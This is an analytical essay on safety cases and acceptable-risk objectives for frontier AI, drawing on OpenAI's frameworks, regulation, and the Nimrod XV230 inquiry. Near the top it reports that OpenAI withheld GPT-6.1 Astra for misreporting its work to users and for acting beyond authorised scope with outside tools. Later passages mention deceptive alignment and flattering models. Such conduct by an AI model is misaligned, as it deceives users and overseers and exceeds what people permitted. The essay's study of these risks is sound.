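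Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Under the terms thezvi describes, the assessors can publicly criticise a safety case but can't veto it. He also argues that their access falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### Why did OpenAI withhold GPT-6.1 Astra?

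In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was worse in two respects. It was more deceptive, in that it was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also did badly on "scope authorization", because it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

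Neither failure corresponds to a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI lists deception there among the ways a model might undermine safeguards, but treats it as a research area and sets no High or Critical level for it. Before the decision, the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already prohibited them from deceiving users. There is no sign that OpenAI had published how much deception, or how many unauthorised actions, would block a release.

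Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which suggests that OpenAI was using something like a comparative objective. Such an objective stops risk from rising with each release, but it keeps risk acceptable only if the previous model was safe enough. If GPT-6 Astra misled users in 2% of difficult tasks, a successor that did so in 1.9% would pass, even if 1.9% was too high.

Altman described withholding the model as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company has a commercial reason to withhold an assistant that ignores instructions and misreports its work. The decision is therefore better evidence that OpenAI acts on its internal tests than that it would withhold a profitable model to protect people who are not its customers.

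### A limit on intelligence

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of objective, which is to limit how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it had good intentions. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor the model.

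OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For each piece of a text, the model gives a probability to the piece that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

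A shared limit on perplexity would need rules for measuring it. Suppose two models both give a certain sentence a total probability of 1 in 10,000. If one divides the sentence into four pieces and the other into eight, their perplexities are 10 and about 3.2, even though they predict the sentence equally well. Laboratories could correct for this by counting letters instead of pieces, but they would still have to agree on which texts to use. The Greek technology site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

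The proposal sets no value for the first threshold and leaves enforcement unspecified. Even with a value, the limit would be a proxy objective, because two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if one could only answer questions and the other could run a company's servers.

### What do governments require?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. In 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California passed its Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

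| Instrument | What developers must do about acceptable risk | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and not develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below them | The developer, with input from others such as its home government |
| EU Code of Practice | Define measurable tiers of risk, justify them, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can examine the reasoning |
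| California's law | Publish and follow a framework that explains its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies safeguards | The developer |

The Seoul commitments and the EU code are both voluntary, but signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. In California, a large developer that fails to publish or follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

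California's law specifies how severe a risk must be before a developer's framework has to cover it, but not how improbable the developer must make it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer that openly accepted a 1% chance of such an incident each year and kept to its published framework would not obviously have broken the rules on frameworks. The EU's AI Office would have stronger grounds to object, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

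OpenAI used this freedom in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It wrote the document to comply with the Californian and European rules, but still described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The two documents define severe harm differently. An accident that killed 200 people would count under the Frontier Governance Framework but would fall well short of the thousands in the Preparedness Framework.

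The newer document sorts capabilities into tiers. The top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, because it considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the rule for accepting risk is partly circular.

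Other parts of OpenAI's approach are closer to good safety-case practice. The company treats the result of a capability test as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having done so. It also records why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. A reviewer with access to this record could use it to decide when the company needs to make its case again.

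### How do the frameworks compare with other industries?

In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

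Stelling and colleagues found that defining risk tolerance was among companies' weakest areas. Almost none set numerical limits on the risk they would accept. Companies also generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development or search systematically for unknown risks.

The scores measure how well the written policies match practices from other industries, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. The criteria also favour numerical limits, which many researchers think nobody can yet verify for AI. That doesn't excuse a company for leaving its risk tolerance undefined, since it could state a limit and admit that its estimates are rough. The assessment predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's guidelines and stage reviews, but OpenAI's later documents have not filled the gap the assessment found in risk tolerance.

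### Who should set the objective?

Developers know the most about their systems and can respond quickly, which is the best argument for letting them set the objective. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical capabilities less than four weeks after suspecting it, while a legislature may need years to change a limit. This is a good reason to let developers choose tests and safeguards, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger other people should face, because engineering knowledge doesn't determine how much is acceptable.

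Developers also profit from a model while outsiders bear much of its risk. Sean Heelan, a critic whom thezvi quotes, sees this in OpenAI's attitude to training. He says the company assumes its training must go ahead and tries to minimise incidents, whereas the public expects it not to interfere with other people's systems at all. If OpenAI can't guarantee that and still train well, he argues, that is the company's problem. Thezvi replies that some expected damage could be acceptable if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but that unlimited damage would be very different. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, for example, as it could the owner of a website that was down for a day.

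Competition gives even a conscientious developer a reason to relax its standard. OpenAI writes that its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It has therefore proposed industry-led standards, "with or without government support", and international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. A common standard would keep a cautious company from losing ground to the others, but all of them would still have an interest in making it lenient.

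A regulator can limit the total risk better than any one developer can. If five developers each kept their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.1%, and the risks were independent, the public would face a yearly chance of about 0.5%. No single company is responsible for that total, and none can reduce it much alone. However, regulators in other industries based their limits on long records of accidents and everyday risks. An AI regulator could borrow their figures for how many deaths are tolerable, but it would have much less evidence about whether a model met them.

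Courts may also become involved. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it has safeguards that third parties have approved. A judge could grant the order without deciding how much risk is acceptable, which would leave that decision to the third parties.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that whether to let AI improve itself without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports a post in which Altman wrote that society will have to decide how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The people who would bear the risk have a strong claim to be heard. But voters can't be expected to choose a perplexity threshold, and a vote in one country would not represent everyone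 a pandemic or large cyberattack could affect.

A legislature, after public consultation, could decide how high a probability of each harm to tolerate, and in return for what benefits. A regulator could turn that decision into capability thresholds and standards of evidence, and developers could argue that their models meet them. Britain's 2025 nuclear review recommended a similar division of roles for nuclear power. No legislature has yet decided how much risk from frontier AI is tolerable, so a handful of executives at each company decide this whenever they approve a model.

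## Does arguing towards a stated objective lead to safer decisions?

Nobody has shown by measurement that safety cases prevent accidents, and one well-documented failure shows that they can give false comfort. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Helmand province in Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. About eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod.

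### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his executive summary. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in the fuselage. The danger had built up over twenty years, as the manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning pack to it in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic extinguisher.

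BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a ministry project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

BAE listed the fire hazard, as H73, but did not assess it properly. It left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable" on a basis that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

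Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half of those years and the air force had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the review called the safety case "archaeological". The team searched old documents for proof that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps.

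The argument failed first, and then the review of it failed. BAE left the claim about H73 undeveloped, which GSN marks with a diamond, and everyone proceeded as if the claim had support. Unlike the missing hazard in the control-system example, H73 was on the list for any reviewer to see. There is much less reason to blame the objective. A fuel tank next to an exposed hot duct, with no extinguisher, would have been unacceptable under any ordinary standard of tolerable risk. The team never assessed the fire against the limit, so a stricter limit would not have helped.

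Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, though he already knew which of the many hazards had caused it. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which a better safety case would not have reversed.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) still called safety cases "invaluable". But he thought the people who operate and maintain a system should help to write them. No one at the Nimrod's home base had taken part, and few there knew the safety case existed. He also recommended the name "Risk Cases", to make clear that the task is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The ministry rejected the name, but *MASSC Issue 3*, British military guidance on safety cases for aircraft, now has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod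 case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors has an appendix on the same pitfalls.

### Does a duty to show safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is more fundamental than careless work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* summarises her criticism that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They look for evidence that supports their conclusion and tend to ignore evidence against it. The bias gets worse if they write the safety case after the design is complete, when finding a serious fault would mean an expensive redesign. Kelly called one result the "apologetic safety case", in which engineers explain why something that doesn't quite work as intended is still fine.

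Suppose that 80% of systems of some type are safe, and that a team looking only for favourable evidence can put together a persuasive file for 95% of the safe systems and 90% of the unsafe ones. After reading such a file, a reviewer should raise the probability that the system is safe only from 80% to about 81%. Suppose a second team looks for faults instead, would find one in 70% of the unsafe systems, and raises no false alarms. If that team finds nothing, the probability rises from 80% to 93%. The first team's file, though it may be longer, is nearly worthless as evidence because the team is almost as likely to produce one for an unsafe system as for a safe one.

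One reply to Leveson is that safety engineers can search for defeaters, as Rushby recommends. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false. For example, the duct that ruptured in 2004 was evidence against any claim that the Nimrod's ducts were sound. Others weaken the support for a claim without showing that it is false, as the refuelling modification weakened the inference from 30 years of safe flying. The search only helps if the people doing it want to find defeaters, and a team under pressure to finish can easily list trivial objections and answer them all.

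Independent reviewers have less to lose from finding a fault, but they also need the time and skill to read the argument and the authority to reject it. QinetiQ was independent, yet it approved reports it had not read. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

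Defenders can also say that Leveson confuses a burden of proof with a presumption. A developer that bears the burden must produce the evidence, and if it can't, the system stays out of service. Under that rule, H73 would have counted against the Nimrod until somebody had assessed it. The assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" reversed the burden, so an unassessed hazard did not weaken the case. This is a good defence of the rule, but it doesn't remove the bias. A developer that must prove safety before it can sell has a strong motive to find favourable evidence, and the rule works only if a reviewer enforces it.

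### How to build the search for danger into the argument

Richard Hawkins of the University of York accepts much of this criticism in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. He thinks engineers already have adequate notations and need a better process. His method keeps Kelly's six steps but requires the authors to stop after adding each layer of claims, look for significant challenges to what they have just written, decide how to deal with them, and make any changes before continuing. Independent reviewers then repeat the search. Once the system is in use, its operators watch for new evidence against the argument.

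Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin infusion pump. The top-level claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and he defines "adequately safe" as every hazard being as low as reasonably practicable. The hazard log lists three hazards: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. The first layer of the argument has one claim for each. Hawkins then raises five challenges before collecting evidence, whereas an author using the six steps alone might start collecting it at this point.

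| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes | Argue for confidence in the document, from its authors' competence and the checks on it |
| Users may modify the pump | Reject the challenge, because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| People may not use the pump as the guide describes | Train users and audit how they use it |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Argue that the search for hazards was thorough, and have users report new ones |
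| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions to their materials | Add the hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the argument |

The allergic reactions show the value of the method most clearly. All three original claims could have been true while the pump still harmed patients. Experience with similar pumps revealed this before anyone had built an elaborate argument on an incomplete list of claims. A safety case for a new technology would have to rely more on analysis and on reports from early users.

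The responses also create work for other people. Training records and audit reports don't exist until hospitals have the pump, so part of the argument still lacks evidence at the time of release. Hawkins marks these points in the diagram so that operators know which claims depend on them. If new evidence undermines one of these claims, the operator may have to restrict or stop use of the pump while engineers reassess the argument. He also recommends keeping a record of rejected challenges, since a reviewer can't otherwise tell whether anyone considered them.

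None of the five challenges concerns the definition of "adequately safe". The method allows authors to challenge any part of the argument, so someone could object that the risk from a hazard can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be too high for a device that patients depend on. But developers have little reason to raise that objection against themselves, so the task suits an independent reviewer. Hawkins has not yet tested the method on a complex system or with independent developers, so the pump example illustrates the method but doesn't establish how well it works.

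### Perceived benefits and measured harm

If safety cases led to better decisions, researchers should find fewer accidents, or at least fewer dangerous designs, where engineers use them. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reviewed the literature and found very little research on whether safety cases are worth their cost. They describe reports of success from big projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three work at York, where the safety case notation GSN was developed, so they had no obvious motive to play down the evidence.

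Habli, Alexander and Hawkins did find studies of what practitioners believe. In 2017, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill published a study for NASA of what it means for assurance cases to "work". An assurance case is like a safety case, but can address any critical property, such as security. Drawing on earlier literature and interviews, the study identified seven claims about the value of assurance cases, including that they organise information better than conventional methods, clarify who is responsible for what, and offer an efficient route to certification. Only one claim, that assurance cases are successful "where suitable", could include preventing accidents, and it is too vague to test. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also point out that the interviews recorded what people said about their own work, and that the literature contained little systematic evidence.

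*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) gives more detail about such opinions. Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, and nine took part: two software developers, two safety analysts, two assessors from an American federal agency, two university researchers and a research engineer. Each had six to 25 years of experience. Cheng and colleagues interviewed them for 45 to 60 minutes, grouped their answers into themes, then asked them to rate each theme's importance from 1 to 5.

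Seven participants said that safety cases helped developers and assessors communicate. Three, including both developers, said that writing one made a team think more rigorously about safety. Participants gave each benefit an average rating of 3.86. One analyst said that writing down an argument made him notice an assumption and ask whether he had evidence for it, which is the effect Kelly and Hawkins hope for. The participants also rated all seven problems they had raised as at least moderately important. The highest-rated was the difficulty of navigating a large safety case. Another was that the format leaves manufacturers free to overlook or omit hazards, so some practitioners share Leveson's worry.

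Cheng and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and safety conferences, and four in five people they invited did not take part, so the nine participants may be unusually interested in safety cases. More importantly, the study had no comparison group and did not measure accidents. A safety case that persuades everyone involved would get high marks for communication even if its conclusion were false, and the Nimrod's safety case did persuade the people who mattered.

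Other research examines the arguments themselves. In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, partly from a survey of mistakes in real ones. For example, it is a fallacy to conclude that a hazard doesn't exist because nobody has reported it, unless somebody has looked. Their work shows that professional safety arguments can contain bad reasoning, and it gives reviewers a list of fallacies to check for. It doesn't show how often a fallacy leads to a wrong decision, since a safe system can have a badly argued safety case.

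The effect of safety cases on harm would be hard to measure. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a dangerous software failure in five years, and a safety case halves that chance. If researchers compared 20 systems without safety cases to 20 with them, they would expect two failures in the first group and one in the second, a difference that could easily be luck. They would need about 430 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Companies also can't build the same aircraft twice to compare methods, and a company that writes good safety cases probably does other things well too, so fewer failures might have other causes.

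Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore want researchers to study how a safety case might change a design. In their proposed study of aircraft software, some engineers would write a safety case in GSN, others would keep only a detailed hazard log, and others would produce the usual certification documents. Researchers would first compare how well each group understood and controlled the hazards, and then count safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the study would be expensive and might not attract funding from industry. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for familiar wheel-braking software with a pilot on board, but might reduce failures in software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If that is right, safety cases should help most with new technology, where engineers have few established rules to follow.

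### What frontier AI safety cases may have lost

Frontier AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in older industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York object that this research uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. They argue that if AI developers don't use the techniques of aviation or nuclear power, the experience of those industries is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

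Feakins and colleagues mainly object that frontier AI safety cases argue largely from tests of a finished model. Engineers regard an aircraft as safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not merely because test aircraft haven't crashed. Feakins and colleagues want a similar record for AI, including which data the developer removed before training and why it chose one design over another. They also think the newer work neglects the systematic identification of hazards and the duty to keep reducing risk, and sometimes misuses the notation. One published argument links evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without explaining why the evidence is enough.

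Their own example, in GSN, has the top goal "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". Below it are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, the developer recognises that it can't remove every dangerous fact from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also adds a further safeguard because that training is imperfect, and names someone who must decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

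This restores the connection between a model's development and the claim that it is safe, but it doesn't supply a better objective. "Does not lead to catastrophic impact" sets no limit on probability, and no evidence could establish such an absolute claim. After the Nimrod accident, Kelly and McDermid advised safety case authors to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe. The example also covers only two hazards, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, and its evidence comes from published research on various models rather than from one system.

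Their suggestion that developers use ALARP doesn't work if the harm is treated as infinite. They propose it for models with even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, where the severity of the harm would seem to be infinite. But any safeguard that reduced the probability at all would then have infinite benefit, so no cost could be grossly disproportionate and the developer could never stop adding safeguards. To use ALARP for such risks, someone would first have to set an objective, either by putting a finite value on the harm or by deciding what probability of it is low enough.

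Feakins and colleagues concede that Buhl and colleagues discuss the whole life of a system, though briefly, and that later work from the AI Security Institute covers steps during development. Defenders of the newer work could use these points. They could add that most of the published examples are sketches, written to find out whether one type of argument could work at all, and shouldn't be criticised for leaving out the other parts of a safety case.

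A stronger defence is that frontier models are not designed in the way aircraft are. An aircraft engineer chooses the thickness of a part and can calculate what load it will bear. An AI developer chooses data and a training method, then has to find out what the model has learned. A record of careful choices is therefore weaker evidence of how the finished model will behave, which justifies giving tests more weight than they have in aviation. It doesn't justify leaving out development, because a developer that knows its training rewarded deception, for example, has a reason to distrust good test results. OpenAI's recent guidelines for safety cases before training suggest that the company now accepts part of this point.

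Other critics would abandon safety cases for AI. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that developers should publish risk reports instead, because safety cases have bad effects on how people reason. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing safety cases done badly, and that good ones collect evidence about risk throughout development. But they have no measurements showing that developers would write good ones. Five years earlier, Habli himself had helped show that the evidence was weak even in the industries with the most practice.

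### Harms that a numerical target leaves out

A developer can also argue well towards an objective and still neglect harms that the objective doesn't cover. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, under such a definition, a model whose training has given it a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who would decide. They also mention models that flatter their users, which could reinforce prejudice or cause psychological harm without producing a catastrophe.

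Small failures matter in themselves and can be early signs of large ones. Nimrod aircraft leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and because nothing terrible followed, people came to see the leaks as normal. A team that recorded only severe events would have missed its best warning. Similarly, an AI developer that counts only catastrophes could ignore a model that deceives users about trivial matters.

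The Ministry of Defence's experience also shows how a numerical target can draw attention away from whatever it leaves out, although in this case the target was financial. From 2000, the organisation responsible for supporting the Nimrod had a goal of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave found that this goal and the accompanying reorganisations distracted senior staff from airworthiness, which had no comparable target. A numerical limit on catastrophes could similarly distract managers from other harms if they were accountable only for the limit.

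Adding every possible harm to the safety case would also be a mistake. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so readers could not see which mattered. A developer can avoid both mistakes by keeping the argument about catastrophes short, setting separate objectives for more ordinary harms, and recording minor failures in a log that anyone writing one of the arguments has to consult.
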